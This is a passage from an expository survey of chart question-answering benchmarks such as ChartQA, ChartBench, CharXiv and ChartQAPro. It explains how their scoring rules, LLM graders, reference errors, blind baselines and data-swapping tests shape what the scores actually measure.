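The other limitation is printed values. According to *In-Depth and In-Breadth* (2025), most ChartQA images are annotated with them, so benchmarks of this kind mainly measure text recognition and do not test whether a model can recover the data from the marks. This is a fair criticism of the generated half. If "12.44" is printed above the bar for 2019, a model can answer the question about youth unemployment in the Gambia without looking at the bar's height.

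The criticism applies less to the human-written half. Even with every value printed on the Brazil chart, a model has to work out what "divergent" means and compare six pairs of numbers. But it does not have to estimate the numbers, which was the step people most often got wrong in PlotQA.

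## How answers are scored

There are thousands or millions of answers to check, so a program usually decides whether an answer such as "5 million tonnes" or 4.9 matches a reference answer of 5. The same answers can earn quite different scores under different matching rules.

### Yes or no

FigureQA's yes/no answers are the easiest to score, but guessing gets about 50% of them right, and the score doesn't show which correct answers were guesses.

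*ChartBench* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2023) reduces the credit a model can get by guessing by testing each fact twice. It turns a question into a true statement and a false one that differ only in one value, such as "Norland harvested 30 million tonnes in 2020" and "Norland harvested 45 million tonnes in 2020". The false value comes from elsewhere in the same chart. The model judges each statement separately and, under a metric called Acc+, gets credit only if it accepts the true one and rejects the false one. A model that always answers "yes" judges half of the statements correctly but scores zero on Acc+. Random guessing scores 25%.

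The researchers also record how often a model gives the same answer to both statements. This confusion rate approaches 100% for a model that doesn't use the chart.

Acc+ measures precision poorly. A model that misreads Norland's bar as 36 could still accept the correct value, 30, and reject 45, because 36 is closer to 30. Xu and colleagues therefore separately score questions with numerical answers, allowing a margin of error.

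### Matching text

In DVQA, an answer is correct only if it matches the reference character for character. This is reasonable for labels that a program copied into the chart, since each has one correct spelling, but it works less well for models that write freely. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026), an audit of automatic answer checkers, describes an expression that was accepted on its own but rejected with a full stop after it. Spaces and punctuation accounted for 93.0% of one checker's failures and 74.1% of another's.

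Kafle and colleagues also scored MOM, their network that spells out labels, under a looser rule that accepted answers within an edit distance of one. This means that at most one character had to be inserted, deleted or replaced to match the correct answer, so "lisit" would pass for "list". On charts with familiar words, the looser rule raised MOM's accuracy on questions whose answer was a label from 12.78% to 23.62%, and its overall score from 40.89% to 45.03%. Nearly half of the labels it got right under the looser rule were therefore one character off.

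The looser rule, which accepts answers that are one character off, helps show whether a model found the right label but misspelled it. It would be a poor general rule because it would also accept "hand" for "land" and 7 for 8.

Masry, Islam and colleagues (2025), in *ChartQAPro*, a successor to ChartQA, give partial credit for text instead. They use a measure called ANLS, which divides the edit distance by the length of the longer string and subtracts the result from 1:

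similarity = 1 − (edit distance)/(length of the longer string)

Their example is "Females" for "Female", which earns 1 − 1/7, or about 0.86. The measure compares spelling and not meaning, however, which produces some odd results:

| Reference | Model's answer | Edit distance | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | Females | 1 | 0.86 |
| Iran | Iraq | 1 | 0.75 |
| increase | decrease | 2 | 0.75 |
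| United States | US | 11 | 0.15 |

The usual version of ANLS gives no credit when the similarity is below 0.5, so "US" would score 0, while the wrong country in the second row would score 0.75. A ChartQAPro score is therefore an average of full and partial credits, not strictly the share of questions answered correctly.

ChartQAPro also gives partial credit for lists by averaging the scores of their items. A model that gets one of two years right earns half a point, whereas LEAF-QA gave full marks for naming one of several correct answers. The published formula compares items by position, so a correct list of years in a different order could score zero.

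### The 5% rule

Exact matching is too strict for numbers that a model has to estimate from the height of a bar. Methani and Ganguly therefore accepted numeric answers within 5% of the true value in PlotQA, and Masry and colleagues adopted the rule for ChartQA to allow for small errors in automatic data extraction. If a is the true answer and p is the prediction, then p counts as correct when

|p − a| ≤ 0.05 × |a|

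This rule is usually called relaxed accuracy. *ChartAgent* (2025) describes it as the standard in the field and lists ten benchmarks and models that use it.

The margin grows with the true answer, whatever kind of number it is:

| True answer | Accepted answers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 3 bars | 3 |
| 20 bars | 19 to 21 |
| 10 million tonnes | 9.5 to 10.5 |
| 45 million tonnes | 42.75 to 47.25 |
| the year 2015 | 1915 to 2115 |

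In the wheat chart, a million tonnes takes up five pixels. The rule therefore allows an error of about 11 pixels for Norland's 45 million tonnes in 2021 but only 2.5 pixels for Sudova's 10 million. A model that places the tops of both bars five pixels too high reads 46 million and 11 million tonnes. The first answer counts as correct and the second as wrong, although the visual error is the same.

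In the extreme case, where the true answer is zero, no error is allowed. *Structure-Token Evidence-Anchored Reasoning for Scientific Chart Understanding* (2026) divides the error |p − a| by |a|, or by 0.00000001 if |a| is smaller than that. This avoids dividing by zero, but the rule still rejects a predicted answer of 0.1 when the true answer is zero.

Under the 5% tolerance, a model can also get credit for reading the wrong mark when a chart's values are close together. In PlotQA's chart of mobile phone operators, the true outdoor ratings range from 3.38 to 3.51, all within 5% of one another, so a model that confuses the operators still gets full credit for any single rating.

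Counts have a similar problem. A count of 3 has to be exact, but from 20 upwards the rule accepts an answer off by one. *Where the Verifier Fails* documents the same effect in a checker with a much smaller margin of 0.01%, which rejected every off-by-one answer when the true answer was below 10,000 and accepted every one from 10,000 upwards.

### When the answer has to be calculated

As in the wheat chart, subtraction magnifies reading errors even when each reading would pass the 5% rule. If a model reads bars of 100 and 95 as 104 and 92, it calculates a difference of 12 instead of 5, an error of 140%.

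More generally, if each reading may be off by a fraction e, the difference between two positive values a and b may be off by as much as

e × (a + b)/(a − b)

as a fraction of the true difference, where a is the larger value. For 100 and 95, (a + b)/(a − b) is 39. To guarantee a difference within 5%, the model would have to read each bar to within about 0.13%, which is probably impossible on an ordinary chart without printed values.

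Other calculations magnify reading errors less. If both readings are within 5%, their sum and average are too, and their ratio is off by at most about 10.5%. The model that read 104 and 92 would get full marks for the sum, 196 instead of 195, but none for the difference. A model may therefore fail a subtraction question and pass an addition question with equally accurate readings and correct arithmetic on both.

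### Years

The rule is most lenient with years. One ChartQA question asks when opinions of Brazil's economy were most divergent. The reference answer is 2015, and the rule accepts every year on the chart because all of them are within 5% of it. Even the wrong answer 2011, when Brazilians were most evenly split, would pass. A model that answered "2000" to every question about a year would be marked correct whenever the true answer was between 1905 and 2105.

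ChartQA's generated questions include some whose answers are years, such as "In what year did Portugal's population reach 10.29 million?" A scoring program that treats the year as an ordinary number and allows the usual 5% error accepts any answer within about 100 years of the correct one.

In 2023, Xu and colleagues excluded years and months from the ChartBench questions scored with the 5% rule because the margin could be wide enough to make the evaluation meaningless. This argument is weaker for months than for years. If months are numbered from 1 to 12, the margin is at most 0.6, so the rule already requires an exact answer.

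For ChartQAPro, Masry and colleagues required an exact match for years, since 2009 would otherwise be accepted when the answer is 2010, but kept the 5% margin for other numbers. They also require exact answers to multiple-choice and true/false questions. The scoring program has to distinguish years from other numbers, because 2015 could also be a number of tonnes.

The older rule is still in use. In September 2026, *Structure-Token Evidence-Anchored Reasoning for Scientific Chart Understanding* used it for ChartQA and mentioned exact matching of years only for ChartQAPro. Keeping the rule makes new ChartQA scores comparable with old ones, but some wrong years still count as correct.

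No margin is obviously the right one. *ChartAgent*, which presents a system for answering chart questions, rescored the ten best models on ChartBench with several margins. Accuracy rose as the margin widened, but the paper's own system ranked first at every margin.

### Language models as graders

Fixed rules can misjudge answers because the same answer can be written in many ways. A program that compares "5 million tonnes" with "5" may reject it, and one that extracts only the number may treat 5 million and 5 billion as equal. Benchmarks can reduce the problem by telling models how to answer. Under ChartQAPro's instructions, models should omit units but copy notation such as "million" or "K" from the chart where needed. The score then depends partly on whether a model follows the instructions.

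Another solution is to have a language model do some of the grading. Researchers give it more or less control over the result:

- For ChartBench's number questions, a language model finds the number in the response, and the 5% rule decides whether it is correct.
- In *ChartAgent*, the reference and the response are both put into a standard form, so that "seven" becomes 7, before a numeric or text comparison.
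- In Tang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *ChartMuseum*, a language model decides whether the answer is correct, which allows for paraphrases.

The first two approaches keep a fixed scoring rule that other researchers can inspect, but they still depend on the language model extracting or converting the answer correctly. Xu and colleagues report that some models' responses were so irregular that many extractions failed even when a stronger language model did them. The model being tested then loses marks for how it writes its answer, which the grader was meant to prevent.

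A model that decides the whole result can recognise that "US" and "United States" are the same country. It can also be too generous with a near miss or too strict about an unusual but correct answer, and replacing it with a newer model can change the scores of systems that have not changed. The effect of such errors is easy to calculate. If the grader wrongly rejects a share r of correct answers and wrongly accepts a share w of incorrect ones, a model with true accuracy t gets a score of

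t × (1 − r) + (1 − t) × w

If a grader rejects 3% of correct answers and accepts 3% of wrong ones, a model with a true accuracy of 90% scores 87.6%, and one with a true accuracy of 20% scores 21.8%. These errors move scores towards the middle and narrow the gap between models. The distortion is worse if the grader favours one model's style, because the error rates then differ between models.

### Questions that need no margin

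Tang and colleagues avoid the need for a margin of error in ChartMuseum by restricting the questions. They argue that a margin makes evaluation less reliable because some questions require exact answers. For charts without printed values, they ask only for comparisons that have a single correct answer, or for exact values that line up with a labelled mark on the axis.

For the wheat chart, "What was Norland's harvest in 2019?" would be acceptable because the bar ends exactly at the gridline for 20. "What was Sudova's harvest in 2020?" would not, because the bar ends halfway between two gridlines. It could be replaced with "Which other bar is closest in height to Norland's bar for 2019?" A reader can find the answer, Sudova's bar for 2020, by eye without estimating any values.

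ChartMuseum requires each question to have at least four possible answers, which rules out yes/no questions and comparisons of two things. It leaves out "why" and "how" questions, whose answers tend to be long and subjective. It also excludes questions that join unrelated tasks, such as adding the highest value in one panel to the lowest in another, because the researchers considered these unrealistic.

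Comparison questions don't measure how accurately a model estimates values. If two bars have values of 20 and 25, a model that reads them as 23 and 27 still answers correctly. The question writer also has to choose bars that visibly differ, because comparing nearly equal bars would again require precise estimates.

Tang and colleagues spent about 20 minutes on each of their 1,162 questions, or about 400 hours in total. That time included choosing the chart, having a reviewer answer the question independently and resolving disagreements.

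### When the reference answer is wrong

All these rules treat the reference answer as correct. For ChartQA's human-written questions, two crowdworkers gave exactly the same answer 61.04% of the time. Some of the mismatched answers differed only in form, such as "3$" and "3 dollars", or 86.33 and 86.3. When Masry and colleagues checked 500 questions by hand and allowed for typos and differences in wording, agreement was 78.55%.

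This disagreement suggests that individual workers made many mistakes, but it does not mean that a fifth of the reference answers are wrong, because the researchers resolved the mismatches themselves. If two workers make independent errors and never give the same wrong answer, they agree only when both are right, so each is right about √0.7855, or 89%, of the time. Ambiguous questions complicate this estimate, since two workers can give different answers that are both reasonable. The researchers accepted matching answers without further checking, so any mistake that both workers made would have remained. The generated questions in the test set are probably sounder, since the researchers removed the invalid ones by hand.

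Reviewers with experience in visualization initially agreed with ChartQAPro's question writers 66.17% of the time. The two groups then revised questions and answers until they agreed. When an answer had to be estimated, they accepted differences of less than 1%, compared with the 5% allowed for models.

*ChartREG++* (2026) found errors in ChartLens-ChartQA, a dataset derived from ChartQA that tests whether a model can point to the marks that support an answer. In some line charts, the marked targets did not match what the question asked about. Other questions referred to information that was not in the chart, such as the increase in Welsh GDP. The researchers corrected these items, but their findings do not give an error rate for ChartQA itself, and some of the errors may have arisen when ChartQA was adapted.

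Wrong reference answers limit how high a model can score by answering correctly. If 3% of them are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores about 97%, and a model can score higher only by matching some of the wrong answers.

Wrong reference answers also make up a growing share of a model's apparent failures as the model improves. If 3% of the references are wrong, a model that correctly answers 60% of the sound questions is marked wrong on 41.8% of all questions, and about 7% of those failures come from wrong references. A model that answers 95% of the sound questions is marked wrong on 7.85% of all questions, and 38% of those failures come from wrong references. By 2025, the best ChartQA scores were around 90%, so even a small error rate in the references could account for a substantial part of the remaining failures.

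A benchmark built from examples that models get wrong can also collect many labelling mistakes. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined ImageNet-Hard, a set of photographs that models had tended to misclassify. Of the 5,464 images that could be matched to newer, more careful labels, 32% had no correct label. In an earlier relabelling, raters had rejected all the proposed labels for 39% of the matched images, compared with 6% of the ordinary ImageNet validation set.

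Language models cannot yet reliably find such errors. *Hard or Mislabeled?* used two models to check 301 of the images and flagged an image only if both classified it as mislabelled. This flagged 17% of the images, although 32% were actually mislabelled. About three-quarters of the flags were correct, but they caught only 40% of the errors.

Human checking is slower but easier to interpret. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) used an algorithm to pick out suspicious labels and showed each one to five workers. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it. Workers could also say that both the given label and the algorithm's suggestion were correct. An audit of ChartQA would need that option for questions like the one about Brazil, where 2011 and 2015 are both defensible. Its workers would also have to solve each question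 before judging the answer.

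## How many questions need the picture

A correct answer earns the same credit however a model reached it. To answer "Did Norland harvest more than Sudova in 2021?", a model can compare the heights of two bars in the wheat chart. It can also turn the chart into a table and compare 45 with 10, read both numbers if the designer printed them on the bars, or guess. If the countries were real, it might simply remember their harvests. Researchers test for each of these routes by taking away or replacing part of the input:

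| Route that avoids comparing marks | Test |
|---|---|
| Calculating from the data | Give the model the gold table |
| Reading printed values | Redraw the chart without them |
| Guessing or remembering | Withhold the chart, or change its data |

### Answering from the gold table

In the ChartQA paper, Masry and colleagues also tested TaPas, VisionTaPas, T5 and VL-T5 with the gold table instead of an extracted one. The FigureQA scores come from its first validation set, because its test sets have no published tables. All figures are percentages:

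| Model | Sees the image | FigureQA, gold table | FigureQA, extracted table | ChartQA, gold table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaPas | no | 98.10 | 90.32 | 51.80 |
| VisionTaPas | yes | 97.59 | 91.46 | 61.84 |
| T5 | no | 95.75 | 87.97 | 59.80 |
| VL-T5 | yes | 96.45 | 88.60 | 59.12 |

TaPas scored 98.10% on FigureQA using the charts' data tables, without the images. A model can compare the values for "Aqua" and "Midnight Blue" in the table, and can also work out from the numbers whether two lines cross and which is roughest. The table even has an advantage over the chart, because it contains the exact numbers behind the reference answers. FigureQA's questions therefore allow models to judge by eye, as Kahou and colleagues had hoped, but do not require it.

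On ChartQA, T5 answered 17 more of the 2,500 test questions correctly than VL-T5. The pictures still add information to the tables, because many of the human-written questions refer to colours, which a table doesn't record. VL-T5 therefore probably made poor use of the image. VisionTaPas beat TaPas by ten points, but its extra arithmetic operations may explain the gain.

Gold-table results leave out the work of building the table from the chart. When tables were extracted from the images instead, TaPas lost almost eight points on FigureQA, and T5 fell from 59.80% to 41.04% on ChartQA. Filling in a table requires finding, matching and measuring the chart's marks, which are visual skills. A gold-table score therefore measures how hard a question is after this visual work is done.

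The reply does not mean that FigureQA meets its original aim, because measuring every mark is a different skill from noticing which is taller. Readers also cannot tell from the score which skill a model used. PReFIL, which never builds a table, scored 94.84% on the same FigureQA questions, higher than all four models with extracted tables.

### Turning the chart into a table

Yi, Zhao and colleagues (2026) call converting a chart into structured data "chart-to-table translation" in their survey, *Multimodal Information Fusion for Chart Understanding*. A common way to answer questions about a chart is to extract its data and then query it, as PlotQA's pipeline did with several separate programs.

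Two models from 2022 and 2023, MatCha and DePlot, replaced most of those programs with one network. MatCha answers questions directly from the image, while DePlot only converts the chart into a text table. A separate language model then reads the table and works out the answer step by step. This language model therefore needs no training on images, and researchers can replace it when a better one appears.

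Mukhopadhyay, Qidwai and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling the Truth*, compared the two approaches on ChartQA's test set. They called a chart simple if its table had two columns and a question simple if a person could answer it in one step. DePlot passed its tables to Flan-UL2, a language model with 20 billion parameters. These are the results on the human-written questions, as percentages:

| Chart | Question | Number of questions | MatCha | DePlot and Flan-UL2 | GPT-4o |
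|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | simple | 149 | 57.00 | 51.60 | 88.59 |
| Simple | complex | 450 | 30.22 | 32.80 | 88.22 |
| Complex | simple | 143 | 45.40 | 30.60 | 81.82 |
| Complex | complex | 419 | 25.29 | 25.20 | 83.29 |

DePlot's pipeline was slightly ahead on multi-step questions about simple charts, where the language model's reasoning could help. It was about 15 points behind on simple questions about complex charts, where the main difficulty is finding the right mark. The pattern was the same on the generated questions, with larger gaps. The language model cannot look back at the chart to correct mistakes in the table.

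GPT-4o takes the chart image directly and scored above 80% in all four groups. So by 2024, the best general-purpose models no longer needed a separate table-extraction program for ChartQA. Researchers still prompt these models to extract the data first. With the prompts in *Charts-of-Thought* (2025), GPT-4.5's accuracy on bubble charts rose from 43% to 86%, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed at 50% on bar charts.

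*RECODE* (2025) describes a system for catching extraction errors. It writes code that redraws the chart, compares the result with the original and corrects the code where they differ. On ChartQA, it beat every system it was compared with. The baseline often confused lines with similar colours, a mistake that becomes visible when the chart is redrawn.

### Reading printed values

*EncQA* (Mukherjee and Ren, 2025) gives another example of a ChartQA answer that a model can copy from the chart's text. To find out how much models depend on such text, researchers can chart the same table twice, once with values printed on the marks and once without.

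Xu and colleagues did this for ChartBench, in which 76.2% of the test charts are unannotated. The table compares the two versions of the same charts for two OpenAI models, in percentages:

| Task | GPT-4V, printed values | GPT-4V, none | GPT-4o, printed values | GPT-4o, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising the chart type | 92.5 | 97.5 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| Checking one value | 72.5 | 7.5 | 87.5 | 37.5 |
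| Comparing values | 67.5 | 57.5 | 72.5 | 80.0 |
| Judging the chart as a whole, such as its maximum | 72.5 | 37.5 | 87.5 | 60.0 |
| Giving a number | 82.0 | 15.0 | 74.0 | 32.5 |
| Average | 77.4 | 43.0 | 83.3 | 61.0 |

Both models became much worse at reading values when the printed numbers were removed, but their ability to compare values changed much less. Apparently they could often see which mark was larger without being able to measure either. The first four rows use ChartBench's paired scoring, under which random guessing would be expected to score 25%. GPT-4V's 7.5% is well below that, so it must often have given the same verdict on both statements in a pair.

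Small differences in this table mean little. The scores in the first four rows are all multiples of 2.5, which suggests that each row covers about 40 questions. GPT-4o's apparent improvement at comparing unlabelled values could therefore come from three questions.

Among open models, scores generally fell more for the stronger ones when the printed values were removed, since removing them has little effect on a model that can't read them. InternLM-XComposer-v2 averaged 73.16% with printed values and 54.80% without them, while its weaker predecessor averaged 12.02% and 14.70%.

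Models also ranked differently on ChartBench and ChartQA. ChartLlama was first of the 18 open models on ChartQA, with 75.76%, but seventh on ChartBench, with 21.30%. GPT-4o scored 85.7% on ChartQA and 59.45% on ChartBench. Missing labels are only one possible reason for these differences, because ChartBench also has more chart types and stricter scoring. The comparison of paired charts is better evidence of the effect of missing labels because the data stay the same.

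*CHAOS* (2025) distorted ChartQA's charts in several ways and found that fading did the least harm, while speckle noise generally did the most. Under speckle, ChartLlama's accuracy fell from 60.08% to 27.28% on the human-written questions and from 90.48% to 26.56% on the generated ones. Fading leaves text legible, whereas speckle can obscure small print, so the results suggest that the models may depend on reading the text. But speckle also blurs the edges of marks, so the results don't prove this.

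### Withholding the chart

Unlike the blind baselines in earlier benchmarks, a modern language model can also use facts from its training text. Charts from Statista or Our World in Data report facts that may appear on many other web pages, so a model may be able to answer a question without the chart.

Li, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *See or Recall*, asked GPT-4o questions from VLAT, VILA and ChartQA, with and without the charts. VLAT is a visualization literacy test designed for people, and VILA extends it with questions and answer options that a language model wrote. The ChartQA questions were the machine-generated half of its test set.

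| Test | Questions | Correct with the chart (%) | Correct only with the chart (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLAT | 53 | 67.9 | 35.8 |
| VILA | 1,103 | 67.8 | 21.2 |
| ChartQA, generated questions | 1,250 | 84.5 | 68.5 |

GPT-4o answered about 16% of the ChartQA questions correctly both with and without the chart. On VILA, that share was nearly half, more than twice the share it answered correctly only with the chart. Part of the difference between ChartQA and VILA comes from the format, since VLAT and VILA provide answer options and ChartQA does not.

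One VLAT question asks for the range of oil prices in 2015. Over 30 runs, GPT-4o chose the correct option, $37.04 to $60.95, about 97% of the time without the chart and 67% of the time with it. When the researchers removed the words "oil" and "2015" as well as the chart, it still chose correctly in 90% of runs. Two of the wrong options were $37.04 to $48.36 and $48.36 to $60.95, and GPT-4o's explanation was that the correct option combined them. It could therefore find the answer from the options, without the chart or any knowledge of oil prices.

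Mukhopadhyay and colleagues gave five models ChartQA questions with either a blank image or an unrelated chart. They sampled 100 questions from each of four categories. Each model answered between 0 and 21 questions per category correctly with a blank image, and between 0 and 20 with an unrelated chart. Lenient scoring of years can't explain these correct answers, because the researchers' scoring program required an exact match.

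Some of the answers matched the benchmark's but were factually wrong, and the researchers suspected that the models had seen test data during training. A matching wrong answer is better evidence of memorisation than a matching correct one, since general knowledge would not supply a false fact, though a guess might still match by chance.

Blind answering is not peculiar to charts. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, tested five models on questions from ten fields, including medical images and documents. At least one model was right without the image on 46.1% of the questions, though any single model would have managed fewer. They trace the habit to training, which rewards a model for looking at the image only by the amount of information that the image adds:

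I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

Here H measures uncertainty about the answer A, first given only the question Q and then given the image V as well. FigureQA's yes/no answers are balanced, so the question alone leaves about one bit of uncertainty, which the chart removes. A model that ignores the chart is therefore penalized on every training question. If a question asks for the 2015 oil price and the model already knows it, the chart removes almost no uncertainty, so the model is penalized very little for ignoring it.

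Models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in how much they use the image. *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Sinha, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) replaced ChartQA charts with blank images and measured how the probability models assigned to the correct answer changed. With the real charts, two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL had accuracies of 78.44% (smaller) and 79.23% (larger). Compared with a blank image, the real chart made the correct answer about 2.6 times as likely for the larger model but only about 6% more likely for the smaller one.

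The researchers took these measurements while the model wrote out its reasoning, which may already have included values from the chart. If so, the image would look less important than it was.

Some newer chart benchmarks also need to be tested without images. *Charts Are Beyond Pixels* (2026) reports that seven models, given no images, scored between 78.48% and 92.41% on multiple-choice questions about the functions of a chart's layers. On questions about which layers are visible above others, InternVL3-8B scored 67.71% without the chart and 56.25% with it.

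### Redrawing the same data

A model that reads the data from a chart's marks should give the same answer when the same data appear in another valid design. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues redrew ChartQA's tables with different colours, patterns, gridlines, legend positions and chart types, and even the best models became substantially less accurate.

*ChartAB* (2025) found that models extracted and matched chart data more reliably after colour changes than after changes to the legend's position or the text style. A new colour does little harm if the legend still identifies it, but moving the legend can cover other parts of the chart.

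Changes of scale are harder. The point halfway between 10 and 100 on a logarithmic axis stands for about 32, but a model that interpolates as if the axis were linear reads 55. *ChartAttack* (2026), a study of misleading charts, reports that an inappropriate logarithmic scale lowered accuracy on data-retrieval questions by 60.2 points in PlotQA but only 7.5 points in ChartQA. A likely reason is the values printed on ChartQA's charts, which stay the same when the axis changes. Accuracy fell by as much as 35 points on ChartQA questions that needed several steps.

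Training can help models with some redrawings. *Chart-RL* (2026) compared reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, with ordinary training on example answers across 25 kinds of redrawing from Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' dataset. Reinforcement learning did better on 18 and worse on two, both involving changes of scale.

Tests that compare chart types without controlling the data are harder to interpret. In *Do MLLMs See What We See?* (2026), Claude scored 46.7% on pie charts and 72.0% on stacked bars, and did well on ordinary bar charts and histograms. But the questions and data may differ between chart types, which could explain some of the gap.

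Mukherjee and Ren avoided much of this problem by generating data from the same kind of distribution for six encodings, including position, length, area and colour, and asking the same kinds of question about each. Nine models still varied significantly in performance with the encoding, and larger models did no better than smaller ones for many combinations of task and encoding.

### Keeping the question and changing the data

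A model that has memorised an answer should repeat it even when the chart changes. Li and colleagues tested this with VLAT-style charts of randomly generated data. In one chart, Apple had the smallest share of the smartphone market, but GPT-4o identified it in only 30% of runs. It generally answered Lenovo, the company with the smallest real share according to its prior knowledge. When the researchers replaced the company names with letters, GPT-4o answered correctly every time.

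Across all the invented charts, GPT-4o scored 44.2% with the real company names and 62.4% without them. Its prior knowledge of the companies had interfered with its reading of the charts. Telling it to focus on the chart made no significant difference.

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Chartographer*, applied the idea to ChartQA, ChartMuseum and CharXiv, a benchmark of figures from scientific papers. They used a vision-language model to convert each chart into data and plotting code, and people checked the difficult cases. For each of 440 questions, a program then drew ten charts with the same design but new data and computed the new answers.

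The table gives averages for nine commercial models, in percentages. The last three columns cover only questions a model answered correctly on the original chart.

| Benchmark | Original charts | New data | Correct new answer | Different wrong answer | Old answer repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | 91.6 | 88.6 | 92.9 | 6.6 | 0.5 |
| CharXiv | 59.2 | 61.6 | 72.6 | 21.4 | 6.0 |
| ChartMuseum | 56.7 | 44.7 | 57.9 | 32.7 | 9.4 |

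On ChartQA, the models almost never gave the original chart's answer when it was wrong for the new chart, so memorised answers probably explain little of their high scores. They may still have read the answers from text printed on the charts, because the new charts keep the original design and a model can read a new number as easily as an old one.

The 12-point drop on ChartMuseum is harder to dismiss. Redrawing the charts did not cause it, since the models scored 57.1% on charts redrawn with the same data. Models kept more of their accuracy on questions they could answer from text than on visual ones. Some of the drop on questions that models first answered correctly must come from lucky answers on the original charts. To check this, Jiang and colleagues ran five OpenAI models twice more, and 216 of 321 failures recurred both times.

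A model may repeat its original answer on an altered chart because it misread the chart, not because it memorised the answer. One ChartMuseum chart shows the ages at which people do various activities, and the question asks which "time waster" lasts longest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly answered "Watching TV" for the original chart, then gave the same answer for an altered version in which it was wrong. Its second explanation fitted the original chart better, but it gave a starting age of about 3 or 4 instead of about 1 or 2. The model seems to have looked at the new chart and misjudged the lengths of the bands. Jiang and colleagues likewise say that their tests cannot separate memory from misreading.

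GPT-4o's ChartQA score fell only from 86.0% to 84.1% when the data changed, although invented data had misled it badly on the smartphone chart in the other study. Li and colleagues suggest that values printed on the charts help explain its high accuracy on ChartQA. If so, GPT-4o may rely on knowledge from its training mainly when it has to estimate the data from a chart's marks.

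## Harder image benchmarks after ChartQA

When ChartQA came out in 2022, the best model answered about half of its test questions correctly. By 2025, several models answered about nine in ten.

| Model | Year | ChartQA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| VisionTaPas | 2022 | 45.52 |
| VL-T5, trained on PlotQA first | 2022 | 51.84 |
| ChartLlama | 2023 | 75.76 |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 85.7 |
| Gemini | 2024 | 87.2 |
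| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | 90.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 2025 | 89.5 |
| Average of nine commercial models, sample only | 2026 | 91.6 |

These figures come from different teams using different prompts, so small differences between rows mean little. Even under identical conditions, a model scoring near 90% on 2,500 questions has a margin of error of about 1.2 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's one-point lead over the open-weight model Qwen2.5-VL amounts to 25 questions. By 2025, ChartQA could hardly rank the strongest models.

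Researchers responded with benchmarks that use charts from more sources, more kinds of question, and images that contain several charts. Some of these changes require better visual perception, for example to compare two unlabelled areas. Others require more searching or arithmetic, so a model can fail even if it perceives each mark accurately.

### CharXiv

By 2024, Wang, Xia and colleagues suspected that high scores on the older benchmarks overstated what models could do. In *CharXiv*, they altered 174 questions from FigureQA, DVQA and ChartQA in two ways. One version kept each chart but asked a new question that didn't follow the old templates. The other kept the kind of question but replaced the chart with one of similar complexity from a research paper.

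Commercial models scored about the same on all three versions. Most of the open models, which had trained on DVQA and ChartQA, did much worse on the altered ones. SPHINX V2 fell the most, from 63.2% to about 29% when only the questions changed. It had apparently learned the style of the benchmarks' questions along with the charts.

CharXiv contains 2,323 charts from papers posted on arXiv, a preprint server, between 2020 and 2023. They cover eight subjects, including physics and economics. Graduate students looked at ten candidate figures at a time and chose a chart that looked different from those already in the collection.

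Each chart has four descriptive questions and one reasoning question. The descriptive questions come from 19 templates and concern basic elements such as titles, axis labels and legends. One in four asks for something that the chart doesn't contain, and the right answer is that the question does not apply. Annotators wrote the reasoning questions for individual charts, often by adapting suggestions from GPT-4V. These questions require comparing or estimating values but no specialist knowledge. The results on 1,000 of the charts were:

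| | Descriptive (%) | Reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92.10 | 80.50 |
| GPT-4o | 84.45 | 47.10 |
| InternVL Chat V1.5, the best open model | 58.50 | 29.20 |
| GPT-4o without the chart | 19.85 | 10.80 |

GPT-4o scored within eight points of people at describing charts but 33 points below them on reasoning. The gap was largest, at 49 points, on questions whose answer was a number that might not appear on the chart. It was 27 points on questions whose answer was text from the chart. The numerical questions could require estimating values, calculating with them, or both, and the score does not separate estimation errors from calculation errors.

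One descriptive task asks how many labelled ticks there are on the two axes together. People got 92.86% of these questions right, GPT-4o 59.82% and InternVL 5.80%, and 20 of the 24 models scored below 10%. Each label is easy to see, but a single missed or repeated tick makes the count wrong, so the task tests the ability to search the axes systematically as much as the ability to see the labels.

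Finding information also becomes harder when a figure contains many plots. On figures with six or more plots, accuracy on descriptive questions dropped by 10% to 30% for commercial models and by 30% to 50% for open ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that the open models dropped more because they had trained on datasets such as DVQA and ChartQA, which have no such figures. Accuracy on reasoning questions was not clearly related to the number of plots.

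People scored 80.50% on reasoning, which is low for questions that are supposed to have one definite answer. The researchers suspect mistakes by the participants or the automatic grader. Either would make it hard to interpret a model's score much above 80%.

### ChartQAPro

CharXiv's charts all come from research papers, whereas ChartQAPro (2025) draws on 157 websites. ChartQAPro's 1,341 images include 258 dashboards, which arrange several charts and key figures on one screen, and 190 infographics, which mix charts with text and pictures.

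Masry and colleagues measured visual variety by converting each image into a list of numbers with CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with text, and averaging the distances between the lists. ChartQAPro averaged 0.53, about twice as much as ChartQA (0.26) and CharXiv (0.27). CharXiv's average may be low partly because a program first narrowed its candidate charts to those that resembled charts in earlier benchmarks.

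The 1,948 questions are also more varied. Annotators wrote examples, had several vision-language models produce more, and then removed or rewrote weak ones. The table shows the accuracy of people and of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in the study, when it reasoned step by step:

| Type | Questions | People (%) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about the chart | 1,081 | 80.00 | 53.61 |
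| Conversation, where a question depends on earlier ones | 311 | 88.70 | 43.84 |
| True or false claim | 244 | 92.00 | 65.16 |
| Multiple choice | 214 | 94.00 | 78.03 |
| Hypothetical, such as a forecast | 98 | 70.42 | 46.11 |
| All | 1,948 | 85.02 | 55.81 |

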